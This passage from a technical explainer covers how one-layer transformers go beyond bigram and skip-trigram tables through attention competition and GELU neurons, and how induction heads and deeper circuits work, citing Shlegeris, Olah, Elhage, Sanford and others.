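| D | 0 | raises F | 0 | raises T |
| Q | very low | none | very low | none |

Given "ACQ", the first head puts nearly all its attention on C, since A and Q have very low scores, and raises T. The second head puts its attention on A and adds nothing. Given "ADQ", the first head attends to D instead and raises F. When the string starts with B, the first head puts its attention on B and adds nothing, and the second head applies the opposite code to the second letter, so "BCQ" leads to F and "BDQ" to T.

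The first head's weights contain the skip-trigram "C … Q T", but it takes effect only when B is absent, because B takes attention away from C. B has no effect of its own on any logit.

Why does this take two heads? Let $u_j$ be the exponentiated attention score of token $j$, $v_j$ the effect of attending to it on T relative to F, and $d$ the contribution of the direct path. With a single head, the logit of T minus the logit of F is

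$$d + \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sum_j u_j} = \frac{\sum_j u_j\,(v_j + d)}{\sum_j u_j}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on the numerator, which has one term per token. The contradiction above therefore applies again. A single head gives different exact probabilities from a skip-trigram table, but it cannot choose correctly between two answers where a sum fails. The argument does not hold for two heads, because their denominators differ. Shlegeris adds that for any fixed $n$, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute functions that patterns over $n$ tokens cannot.

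### Olah's reply

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, accepted the example and called it clarifying. He understood the behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams. He used "skip-trigram" to name a pair of QK and OV entries, in which the QK entry determines how strongly the head implements that pattern when others are also present. He compared this to molecular biology, where each protein has some affinity for binding to another, and a protein with a higher affinity can block one with a lower affinity. The affinities are still correct when this happens, but one has to consider which proteins are present together.

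Olah said he had known that skip-trigrams compete, but had not realised that competition could produce an exclusive-or. He also thought the paper had misled readers with the phrase "independent skip-trigram models", which referred to the separate heads and did not mean that the skip-trigrams within a head act independently.

Little dispute remains about the mathematics. The two circuits and the softmax together determine the output exactly, which a plain sum of skip-trigrams does not. Because tokens compete for attention, a head is also sensitive to how often a token occurs. If "keep" has an attention score of 10 and a marker at the start of the text has a score of 0, one "keep" already receives almost all the attention, and a second changes almost nothing. If the scores are 0 and 5, one "keep" receives 0.7% of the attention and two receive 1.3%, nearly double. A skip-trigram table has the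 same entry for both cases.

### Trained models that use competition

Shlegeris expected ordinary training to find solutions like his, and later experiments with small models support this. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model with two heads and no MLP, trained to identify the pair of "signal" numbers, each from 1 to 4, that appear earlier in a sequence. Each head learned a strict order of priority. The first attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The second uses the reverse order.

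A head with such an order carries information about tokens it does not attend to. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to the 3, which rules out a 2, so it raises the answers (3,3), (3,4) and (3,1). The second head attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, so it raises (4,4), (4,3) and (4,2). The pair of 3 and 4 is the only answer that both heads raise. The model learned this arrangement even though a single head of width 4 or more could also solve the task. Someone who read each OV entry as a separate skip-trigram would misjudge what the heads do.

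Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) also found some evidence in a real language model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, they studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model. Attention in its first layer has only token and position embeddings to work with, as in a one-layer model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' outputs and looked for rules that predict when each feature is active. Some features follow a rule much like a skip-trigram. For example, one first-layer feature is active when the text contains "If" and the current token is "then". They also found absence rules, in which an earlier token suppresses a feature. For example, a feature that promotes "English" after "speaks" when a Canadian city came earlier might have an exception for Montreal, because the head would attend to "Montreal" and this would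 suppress the feature.

More than a quarter of the first-layer features in GPT-2 small had such a rule, according to a rough test based on the weights. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues took the strongest combination of earlier and current token and checked whether another token, a distractor, would attract more attention and lower the feature's activation. In actual text, a small but noticeable share of the passages that matched a skip-trigram also contained its distractor, and the feature was usually weaker in those passages. They did not measure how this competition affects next-token predictions.

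### Reading the weights without the data

The larger disagreement is about what it takes to understand a parameter. By Shlegeris's standard, someone understands a parameter only if they can tell its role without learning more about the other parameters or the training data. The parameters in his two heads fail that test. In the first head, the high score for B makes sense only once one knows that B has no effect on the logits and that C and D have scores of 0.

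He also imagined a head in a real language model that makes nouns more likely if they are related to those in a news article. Its skip-trigrams would worsen predictions in a file of Python code, but the head could switch them off by attending strongly to Python keywords and adding nothing. Its largest OV entries would all concern news, so a list of skip-trigrams would omit this mechanism. Shlegeris did not claim that any model does this, only that one should not rule it out without evidence. He concluded from such cases that interpretability should take the dependence on the data as given.

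Olah agreed that researchers should use the data, but worried more about explanations that hold only for some of it. In early work at Anthropic, he had tried to explain how language models do arithmetic by running them only on arithmetic expressions. He found clear patterns, but they did not hold on ordinary text, where the same components mostly did other things. He wants to know whether a model will be safe in situations unlike its training, so he preferred a complete account of the mechanism, such as a full table of binding affinities, to a list of which proteins block which in practice. One can work out the blocking from the affinities and a list of what occurs together, but cannot work out the affinities from the blocking.

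Still, it is hard to decide which entries matter without looking at the data. Elhage and colleagues called the increase for "keep … in bay" a bug, but as Olah pointed out, it is a bug only relative to English text. It is encoded in the weights like any other skip-trigram. The weights are enough to compute the output for any given text, but they don't show which texts occur.

### Choosing between two names

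Indirect object identification, a task researchers often use to study deeper models, provides a more practical case against the skip-trigram table. Given "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to predict "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small does this with several kinds of attention heads, each using the results of earlier ones. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a single attention layer on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence contains a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a second marker, after which the model must give the name that occurred only once. With six names, there are 60 such sequences.

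With one head, the model gave about 50% to each of the two names, and with two it reached 100%. The first head raises the scores of both names by similar amounts. The second mainly raises the correct name's score and lowers the repeated name's, so the two heads' contributions add up for the correct name and cancel for the repeated one.

Adhikari presents this as an argument in the spirit of Shlegeris's, on the grounds that skip-trigrams can't solve the task. That is true of skip-trigrams that ignore position. Suppose each occurrence of a name adds $s$ to its own logit, and the table treats all names alike. The correct name occurs once, so its logit must be higher than those of the names that don't occur, which requires $s > 0$, and higher than that of the name that occurs twice, which requires $s < 0$.

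But because the template is fixed, a plain sum with one term per token can still pick out the right name. If a name gains 1 for appearing in either of the first two slots and loses 1 for appearing in the third, then in "John Mary John" the scores are 0 for John, 1 for Mary and 0 for everyone else. Shlegeris allowed sums of this kind in his proof, where an entry may depend on a token's position. This scoring also suggests why one head fails. Attention weights are never negative, so a single head can't raise a name in one slot and lower the same name in another, and the second head supplies the subtraction.

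Adhikari's trained model does not follow this recipe exactly. The second head attends to the repeated name in the third slot and also to whichever of the first two names is correct. In a single layer, this preference for the correct name can hold only on average over many names. For a given pair of names in the first two slots, the third name can change how much attention is left for them but not the ratio between them, because each score depends only on the token, its position and the final marker. The heads therefore seem to use competition, although the task as set does not require it.

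Without position embeddings, accuracy fell to about 70%. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the experiment did not test unseen sequences. It also did not vary the distance between the names or the words around them. In ordinary sentences, a name's position does not reveal its role. The result shows that choosing between two names in a fixed pattern does not need a second layer, but not whether one layer could do the task in natural text.

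### What a GELU neuron adds

Neurons can raise both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without the false phrases that a single head would add. Let $a$ be 1 if a head has brought over information from an earlier "keep", and 0 otherwise. Let $b$ be 1 if the current token is "at". Now give a neuron the output

$$\text{GELU}\big(4(a+b) - 6\big)$$

| "keep" earlier | "at" now | Input to GELU | Output |
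|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −6 | 0.00 |
| yes | no | −2 | −0.05 |
| no | yes | −2 | −0.05 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 1.95 |

The neuron is active only for the combination of "keep" and "at". If its output were the sum of separate contributions from the two words, the first and last outputs would add up to the same total as the middle two. Instead, the first and last add up to 1.95, and the middle two to −0.10.

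To repair the error, let the head write its information about "keep" in a direction that the neurons read but that has no direct effect on "mind" or "bay". The neuron for "keep" and "at" then raises "bay", and a second neuron, for "keep" and "in", raises "mind". If we choose output weights that match the increases the head used to give the correct phrases, the contributions are:

| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
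|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | 2.00 | −0.03 |
| "keep … at" | −0.05 | 1.20 |
| "in", without "keep" | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| "at", without "keep" | 0.00 | −0.03 |

The false increase of 1.5 for "bay" after "keep … in" is gone, and what remains is too small to matter. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes a different fix, adding a term for three-way interactions to the attention mechanism. An ordinary one-layer model with an MLP doesn't need that term to correct this error.

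The neuron still depends on the head. If other tokens take half the attention away from "keep", $a$ drops to 0.5, the input to GELU is 0 and the neuron outputs 0. Competition for attention affects the neurons' inputs as well as what the heads add directly to the logits.

A true trigram works the same way, with a previous-token head in place of the one that finds "keep". If "COVID-19" consists of the tokens "COVID", "-" and "19", a skip-trigram "COVID … - 19" would raise "19" after every later hyphen in the text, such as the one in "long-". A previous-token head alone would raise "19" two places after "COVID", whatever token came in between. A neuron that combines "COVID" from the previous-token head with "-" from the current position raises "19" only after "COVID-".

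Neurons can also change predictions that depend only on the current token. *Weight-based Decomposition* notes this for models with bilinear MLPs, where the current token's interaction with itself contributes to the bigram table. GELU neurons read the current token too, so in gelu-1l the direct path $W_U W_E$ gives only part of the bigram predictions.

### How many trigrams fit

In principle, one layer can hold a complete trigram table. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that a single layer with $n-1$ heads can reproduce any n-gram model exactly, so two heads are enough for trigrams. Each head picks out one of the preceding tokens, and the model gives every possible history its own dimension. The proof assumes hard attention, in which a head can attend to one position and ignore the rest. Svete and Cotterell left out the soft attention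 that real models use because it always gives every earlier token some weight.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this construction needs 2.5 billion dimensions, one for each possible pair of preceding tokens. gelu-1l has 2,048 neurons, or one for every 1.2 million pairs. With that vocabulary, its embedding and unembedding matrices hold about 51 million parameters, the MLP about 2 million, and the attention layer about 1 million if its heads are together as wide as the model. The total is roughly 54 million parameters, while there are 125 trillion possible trigrams, or about 2.3 million per parameter. Even at 32 bits per parameter, the model has fewer bits than there are possible bigrams.

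Although most possible trigrams never occur, gelu-1l was trained on 22 billion tokens, about 400 per parameter, so it couldn't have stored a separate number for every trigram in its training data unless most were repeats. Compression is possible because many tokens behave alike. One neuron can respond to a class of earlier tokens combined with a class of current ones, and superposition allows a neuron to take part in many combinations that rarely occur together.

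*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) supports this view with artificial data. Transformers learned n-gram models more accurately when the probabilities for different histories shared many parameters than when they shared few. A one-layer model can therefore store some trigrams, along with broad regularities that cover many more, but its capacity falls far short of a complete table of unrelated entries.

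### Features of Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model has only 512 neurons, but it uses them for such combinations. A sparse autoencoder extracted features from these neurons, including one that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Bricken and colleagues say that attention alone could in principle implement features like this, but in practice the model also uses the MLP.

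Other features depend on far more than three tokens. Some respond to a type of text, such as DNA sequences or Arabic script. Others respond to one token in one type of text. Bricken and colleagues found surprisingly many of these, and one of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In a larger dictionary, this feature splits into more specialised ones, including one for machine learning, which raises "dataset" and "classifier", and one for gravitation and field theory, which raises "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

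Bricken and colleagues explain why such features might be useful. If the model represented "the" and "physics" separately, its logits would be the sum of what usually follows "the" and what usually occurs in physics. A feature for the combination allows a sharper prediction than that sum. They also caution that their training method rewards having few features active at once, and one feature for "the in physics" is sparser than two separate ones. The autoencoder may therefore have produced more combined features than the model really has, although they believe the combinations are real to some extent.

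The most striking case is the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which open-source software licences often contain. In the larger dictionaries, a sequence of features appears to track part of the phrase token by token, each raising the probability of the next token. Bricken and colleagues describe this as apparent memorisation and suspect that the mechanism is noisy, because so few neurons have to store so much. A bigram table would often fail to predict the next word in such a phrase, because "A" can precede almost any noun.

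### How well the tables fit

The phrase "only bigrams and trigrams" correctly describes the kind of information that reaches the prediction in a one-layer model. Each earlier token contributes as a particular token at a particular position, with no record of its neighbors, and the associations between tokens all come from training. But the phrase is wrong about how many tokens can matter at once and how they combine. Heads can average over a whole passage to detect its topic or language, one token can block another's effect, and neurons can respond to combinations of tokens.

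No one appears to have published a figure for how much of the performance of gelu-1l, or a similar language model, depends on these extras. Participants in a research programme run by Redwood Research studied the question for attention-only models. In Shlegeris's informal summary of their results, bigrams and skip-trigrams described the model fairly well, but not excellently. Friedman and colleagues found that about 100 skip-trigram-like rules were enough to describe most attention features in GPT-2 small well, with a better fit in the early layers. Their test was lenient, because the rules only had to separate the passages where a feature was most active from passages where it was not active at all.

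Training may also produce a model that does less than the tables. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Markov*, analysed single-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. A model that has learned the bigram statistics achieves the lowest possible loss. For some data and some architectures, though, training can get stuck at a worse solution that ignores the current token and predicts only from how common each token is overall.

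The closest measurement on natural text is in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), which compares n-gram rules with the predictions of a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories. A comparable test of gelu-1l would also need a fitted skip-trigram model, because an n-gram table with a short history ignores the distant tokens that attention can reach.

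## What a second layer makes possible

Every head in a one-layer model reads tokens without their context. When the last "Barack" in the example sentence attends to "Smith", the vector at "Smith" identifies that token but contains no information about the "Barack" just before it. Heads in a second layer can use such information because they read a residual stream to which the first layer has already written. Elhage and colleagues regard this as the key difference between the two kinds of model, since a second layer would otherwise only add more skip-trigrams. They argue that it makes the model behave less like a look-up table and more like a program running an algorithm. The algorithm they found continues patterns from the current text that never occurred in training.

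### Three kinds of composition

Let $o_i$ be the sum of everything the first-layer heads write at position $i$. A second-layer head then reads $x_i + o_i$ instead of $x_i$, and its attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ has four parts:

$$(x_i + o_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\,(x_j + o_j) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j + o_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, o_j + o_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, o_j$$

The attention score of a second-layer head is a sum of four parts. The first is the score a one-layer model would compute. In the second, the query depends on what an earlier head moved to the current position, which is called Q-composition. In the third, the key depends on what an earlier head moved to the attended position, which is called K-composition. The fourth uses both. K-composition lets a head find a token by its surroundings, such as the token before it.

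In V-composition, the first layer changes what a second-layer head passes on. The second-layer head sends $W_{OV}(x_j + o_j)$, where $o_j$ contains information that position $j$ received from earlier positions. If a first-layer head and a second-layer head both attend to the previous token, the second passes on information from the token two places back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern, the product $A^{2}A^{1}$ of the two heads' patterns, and its own OV matrix, $W_{OV}^{2}W_{OV}^{1}$. Two layers with 12 heads each contain 144 such pairs.

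V-composition is the smaller extension of the one-layer model. If all the attention patterns are frozen, as in the one-layer thought experiment, the logits are still a linear function of the tokens, with more terms. Q- and K-composition change the attention patterns, so they don't reduce to extra heads like those in a one-layer model.

### An induction head on five random tokens

Given a start marker followed by the random sequence "fork moon seven grey moon", the in-context bigram predicts "seven", even though no statistic of English makes that word likely here. Two attention heads are enough to produce this prediction.

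1. A first-layer head attends from each position to the one before and writes a copy of that token into a separate part of the stream. Each position now holds its own token and its predecessor.
2. A second-layer head forms its query from the current token, "moon", and its keys from the stored predecessors. Only one key matches, the one at "seven".
3. The head copies the token at the matching position, "seven" itself, and raises its logit.

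Suppose a match scores 10 and everything else scores 0.

| Token | Predecessor stored by the first head | Score from the last "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| start marker | none | 0 |
| fork | start marker | 0 |
| moon | fork | 0 |
| seven | moon | 10 |
| grey | seven | 0 |
| moon | grey | 0 |

The second head puts $e^{10}/(e^{10}+5)$, or 99.98%, of its attention on "seven". Since the score depends only on whether two tokens are equal, the same weights work for any tokens in any order, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

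Swapping two tokens gives "fork seven moon grey moon", where the right answer is "grey". Both versions contain the same tokens and end in the same one, so a one-layer head that ignores position must give the same output for both. A head that attends by position could tell these two apart, but it would have to work for every position the earlier "moon" could occupy.

When the current token has occurred several times, the task can mean repeating either its most recent continuation or its most frequent one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate construction for each. In the string ACABDACDC, the last C has previously led to A and then to D, so the first rule predicts D, while the second leaves A and D tied. The head in the table above would split its attention equally between the two, reproducing the in-context frequencies, unless a small bonus for later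 positions breaks the tie.

Elhage and colleagues mention a different algorithm for models that keep position embeddings in the residual stream. In these models, a first-layer head can find the earlier "moon" and copy its position, and a second-layer head can use that position, moved forward by one, as its query. This version relies on Q-composition and still takes two steps.

### The two-layer model of 2021

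The evidence that trained models do this comes first from a two-layer attention-only model. Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. For K-composition, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}$$

minus the value expected for random matrices of the same shape, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the published figure, one first-layer head stood out. It attended mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads read from it through K-composition. The other heads appeared to work as a larger set of skip-trigrams.

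They then ran the model on a block of tokens drawn uniformly at random and repeated three times. The second-layer heads attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, as the theory predicts. This is a severe test because statistics about which tokens go together don't help predict random text. When the current token has no earlier occurrence, the heads attend to the start marker and add almost nothing to the output.

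The weights supported the same conclusion. An induction head has to match equal tokens and then copy what it attends to, so both the K-composition part of its QK circuit and its OV circuit should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end of both measures. The researchers had selected these heads for their strong K-composition, but this did not guarantee the result, because strong composition need not be positive and the selection did not favour copying in the OV circuit.

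Virtual heads mattered little in this model. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns and reran the model several times, each time allowing paths through one more head. The paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly. Because the attention patterns stayed fixed, this test measures only V-composition.

The figure that began this analysis contained an error, which Olah later explained in a published correction. To save computation, the team's software had reordered products of matrices. Reordering is safe for eigenvalues and for the sum of the diagonal, but it can change the norm. For example, with

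$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

the product $AB$ is zero, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1. By accident, the faulty quantity measured how far a head builds its query from the same part of the stream that the earlier head wrote to. Induction heads do exactly this, so they stood out and most other composition disappeared from view.

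The corrected figure shows more composition overall, though the link to the previous-token head is as important as before. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The explanation of how induction works still holds, and the tests on random tokens did not depend on the faulty figure. However, the model no longer fits the simpler picture of one composing head alongside skip-trigrams.

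Induction heads also make attention patterns harder to use as explanations. The second-layer head's pattern shows which token the model is about to repeat, but not that the choice depended on the token before it. Gradient-based attribution methods can miss this dependence too. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to that token's key have almost no effect, so these methods assign little influence to the preceding token even though it determined the choice.

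### How induction heads form during training

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed up with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which examined how much of in-context learning these heads explain. It also linked the heads to a sudden drop in the loss during training. Induction heads emerge in large language models at around the same time as this drop, as described in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024). The usual explanation for the suddenness is that neither half of the circuit reduces the loss without the other. A one-layer model has no second layer to hold the second half, so if this explanation is right, the model should miss whatever part of the drop comes from induction.

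Two things happening together doesn't show that one causes the other, so Singh and colleagues built a smaller setting in which they could intervene during training. Their two-layer attention-only models were given two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same class as one of the two. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could find the right one only by looking back. For a while accuracy stayed near 50%, because the model had learned to choose between the two labels present but not which of them belonged to the last image. Then the loss fell abruptly and accuracy reached 99.99%, just as induction heads formed in the second layer.

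These results show a more complex circuit than one previous-token head feeding one induction head. All the second-layer heads showed some induction-like behaviour, and their effects added up. The strongest head reached about 98% accuracy by itself, but the remaining heads did about as well without it. Removing heads one at a time would therefore have suggested that almost none of them mattered. The connections between layers were many-to-many, with three previous-token heads feeding several induction heads. A model with a single working head in the second layer still learned the task, but later in training.

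Singh and colleagues also held parts of the computation fixed throughout training. They concluded that three smoothly developing components interact to produce the sudden drop in the loss. One copies the label to the output, a step that earlier work tended to treat as easy. The timing may differ in language models, since the data were images with random labels, but the experiment shows that gradual changes in a model's components can produce an abrupt change in the loss.

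### A lower bound for one layer

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that one layer can't do the job of induction heads unless it is very large. Researchers had found induction heads only in deeper models, which left open whether one layer could do the same job in some other way. The proof uses a version of the task in which the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none.

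The theorem concerns sequences of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves the task on all of them, then

$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

This means that in a one-layer transformer, the product $hmp$ of the number of heads, the width and the precision must grow at least in proportion to $n$. If the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols, a two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads, a constant width and a precision that grows with $\log n$, which makes its $hmp$ exponentially smaller.

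The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ and wants to know the bit $f_{i^*}$, but only Alice may send a message. She doesn't know which bit he wants, so her message must be at least $k$ bits long. If it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would give the same answer for both at a position where they differ.

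Now write a sequence that alternates between the two people's symbols and ends in a question mark:

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and all his other symbols to 0. If Alice has 0, 1, 0 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is "0 0 ? 1 0 0 ?". The only earlier question mark comes just before the bit Bob wants, so a model that solves the induction task outputs that bit at the end.

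Alice and Bob can compute a one-layer model's output at the last position without showing each other their symbols. Each head's output at that position is a weighted average of values from all positions. In a single layer, the weight and value of $f_i$ depend only on $f_i$, its position and the final question mark, so Alice can compute them for her own symbols. She sends Bob the weighted average of her values, which is $m$ numbers, and their total weight, which is one more. Bob computes the same quantities for his positions, combines the two averages according to their total weights, and applies the rest of the model.

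Each number takes a multiple of $p$ bits, so the message for all $h$ heads has at most $Chmp$ bits for some constant $C$. It must have at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, which gives

$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

Bob can apply any function to the heads' combined output, so adding an MLP of any size after the attention layer does not change the bound.

With two layers, the protocol fails at the step induction depends on. The first layer may have added the preceding symbol $e_i$ to the position of $f_i$ before the second layer computes a key there, and Alice doesn't know $e_i$.

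The limit on what a single layer can do must depend partly on its size, because a layer with one head for each earlier position could bring the whole text to the last position, where a sufficiently large MLP could find the match.

### The bound applied to gelu-1l

Because the theorem leaves $C$ unspecified, it gives no direct limit for a particular model. But we can repeat the argument with numbers that fit gelu-1l. Suppose the model has a width of 512, divided among eight heads of width 64, and reads 1,024 tokens at a time. These are ordinary settings for such a model.

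A head of width 64 needs 64 numbers for its average and one for the total weight, so eight heads need 520. With $p = 16$, the proof allows values up to $2^{16}$ and rounds to 48 bits after the binary point, so each number takes about 65 bits, including the sign. The whole message is therefore roughly 34,000 bits long, while Alice's string has only 511 bits in a text of 1,024 tokens. At this message size, the three-symbol argument rules out induction only for texts longer than about 68,000 tokens.

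But a language model has far more than three symbols, and the same counting gives a tighter limit when Alice's symbols can be almost any token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each symbol carries about 15.6 bits, so her 511 symbols carry about 8,000 bits, roughly a quarter of what the message can hold. The limit drops to about 4,300 tokens, or twice that at 32 bits of precision.

So the theorem doesn't rule out perfect induction in gelu-1l at its assumed context length, though it would for texts only a few times longer. This doesn't make induction plausible there, because the proof allows for any function after attention, while gelu-1l has only 2,048 neurons to unpack what the heads have compressed. The proof also doesn't account for training. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues, who found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on an induction task that two-layer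 ones learned. The practical case against induction in gelu-1l rests more on such findings than on the proof.

The theorem requires the right answer on every possible sequence, so a model that repeats earlier pairs only some of the time, or only for certain tokens, does not contradict it.

### Solutions that exist but training misses

A one-layer model may fail because no choice of weights solves the task, or because training doesn't find weights that do. Markov chains are random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of recent ones. Experiments with them can separate the two cases because the best possible prediction is known.

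Makkuva and colleagues used sequences of zeros and ones in which a 0 is followed by a 1 with probability $p$, and a 1 is followed by a 0 with probability $q$. Here $p$ no longer stands for precision. Both probabilities stay fixed throughout training, so the weights can store them and the model doesn't have to infer them from the current sequence. The best predictor is a bigram table with two rows, which a single layer can represent for every $p$ and $q$ using only the current symbol, without attention.

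With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. A single-layer model with tied weights (the same vectors for embedding and unembedding) got stuck at the unigram prediction of about 0.38 in both cases. Its loss was about 0.67, while the lowest possible loss was about 0.62.

Makkuva and colleagues proved that for $p + q > 1$ this solution can be a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. The direct path suggests why. If $e$ is the vector that distinguishes 1 from 0, tying the weights means that a current 1 changes the logit of another 1 by $e \cdot e$, which is never negative. But when $p + q > 1$, a 1 makes another 1 less likely, so near $e = 0$ the direct path can only push the prediction in the wrong direction. With separate vectors for input and output, the change in the logit can have either sign, and the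 local minimum becomes a saddle point, where some small change to the weights lowers the loss.

In experiments, single-layer models with untied weights reached the bigram solution, as did models with two or more layers, tied or not. The deeper models first stalled at the unigram loss and then improved. Depth helped models reach a solution that a single layer can already represent, and untying the weights helped just as much.

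More layers did not always help. In a second set of experiments, the next symbol depended on the one before the current symbol. A previous-token head would supply the needed information, but models of every depth tried made only the unigram prediction, even after a broad search over training settings. Restricting attention to a small enough window of recent symbols fixed this. A single-layer model succeeded with a window of 40 symbols but failed with one of 100, and deeper models needed even narrower windows. Previous-token heads do form in language models, so the failure may be specific to these data and training settings.

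### Matching more than one token

The chains in those experiments stayed the same from one sequence to the next. If every sequence comes from a new chain, stored statistics are useless and the model has to count within the sequence. When the next symbol depends on the last $k$, the model should find every earlier place where those $k$ symbols occurred and use the frequencies of what followed. An ordinary induction head does this for $k = 1$.

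Longer matches might seem to need more layers or more heads. Earlier constructions used two layers with $k$ heads, or three layers with one head each. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each suffice for every $k$. The first head attends to the $k$ preceding positions with weights in the ratio $3 : 9 : 27$ and so on, heavier for positions further back. For $k = 2$, the summary stored at position $n$ is

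$$v_n = \tfrac{1}{4}\, e(x_{n-1}) + \tfrac{3}{4}\, e(x_{n-2})$$

where $e(x)$ is a vector with a single 1 for the symbol $x$. The unequal weights preserve the order of the symbols. The MLP between the layers then works out a second summary, which covers the current symbol and the one before it:

$$u_n = \tfrac{1}{4}\, e(x_n) + \tfrac{3}{4}\, e(x_{n-1})$$

At the last position $T$, the second head compares $u_T$ with every earlier $v_n$. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 only if the two pairs contain the same symbols in the same order. If the order is reversed, the cosine is 0.6. The head multiplies this cosine by a large constant, so nearly all its attention goes to the exact matches. Neurons compute $u_n$ in this construction, whereas an earlier version used a second head in the first layer.

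The construction is far from directly usable in a language model, because it needs a width of $6S + 3$ for $S$ symbols, about 300,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000, and its precision has to grow with $k$. Still, small trained models learned something similar. In a two-layer model trained on chains with $k = 3$, the first head attended to the three preceding positions with increasing weight and ignored the rest. The proof that gradient descent finds a solution covers only $k = 1$, in a simplified model where most components are set in advance and only the position weights and one attention strength are learned.

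This success is consistent with the failures in Makkuva and colleagues' experiments. The later models encode the distance between tokens directly, which makes it easier to attend to a fixed offset, and they were trained on a new chain for every sequence.

### Following several links

Some tasks need more than two layers. In $k$-hop induction, the model applies the induction rule repeatedly, starting each new search from the previous answer. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) illustrates this with the string "baebcabebdea". The last letter is "a", and the most recent earlier "a" is followed by "b", so the one-hop answer is "b". The second hop starts from that "b", the seventh letter. The most recent "b" before it is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c".

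Following $k$ links one at a time would seem to take about $k$ layers. But $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ are enough, with one head per layer and a constant width:

| Hops | Layers that suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2–3 | 3 |
| 4–7 | 4 |
| 8–15 | 5 |
| 16–31 | 6 |

The model can use fewer layers because it processes all positions in parallel. After two layers, every position holds a pointer to the position of its one-hop answer. In the string above, the twelfth position points to the seventh, and the seventh points to the fifth. In the third layer, the twelfth position reads the pointer stored at the seventh and now points to the fifth, two hops away. Every other position makes the same kind of jump, so the fourth layer can join two of these two-hop pointers to reach four hops. Each further layer doubles the distance.

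Sanford and colleagues show that, whatever the design, the depth must grow with $\log k$ if the model is small relative to $k$, assuming an unproven conjecture from the theory of parallel computing. The conjecture is that many machines with limited memory need about $\log N$ rounds of communication to tell one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of half the size. The lower bound for one layer doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

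Trained models followed the predicted pattern. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks with up to 16 hops, using sequences of 100 symbols from an alphabet of four. Four-layer models handled up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. The attention patterns often matched the intermediate pointers of the construction. The experiment shows that training can find the doubling method, but with so few symbols and such short sequences, it doesn't show that language models use the method on text.

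A model can write out intermediate results instead of using more layers, though this is less efficient. If a one-layer model of modest size is allowed to produce extra tokens before it answers, it needs at least $k$ of these tokens to follow $k$ hops, and a number proportional to $k$ is enough. The same layer can read each written token on the next pass, so the model follows the hops one at a time instead of doubling the number covered with each added layer.

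## How much of a deep model still follows n-gram statistics

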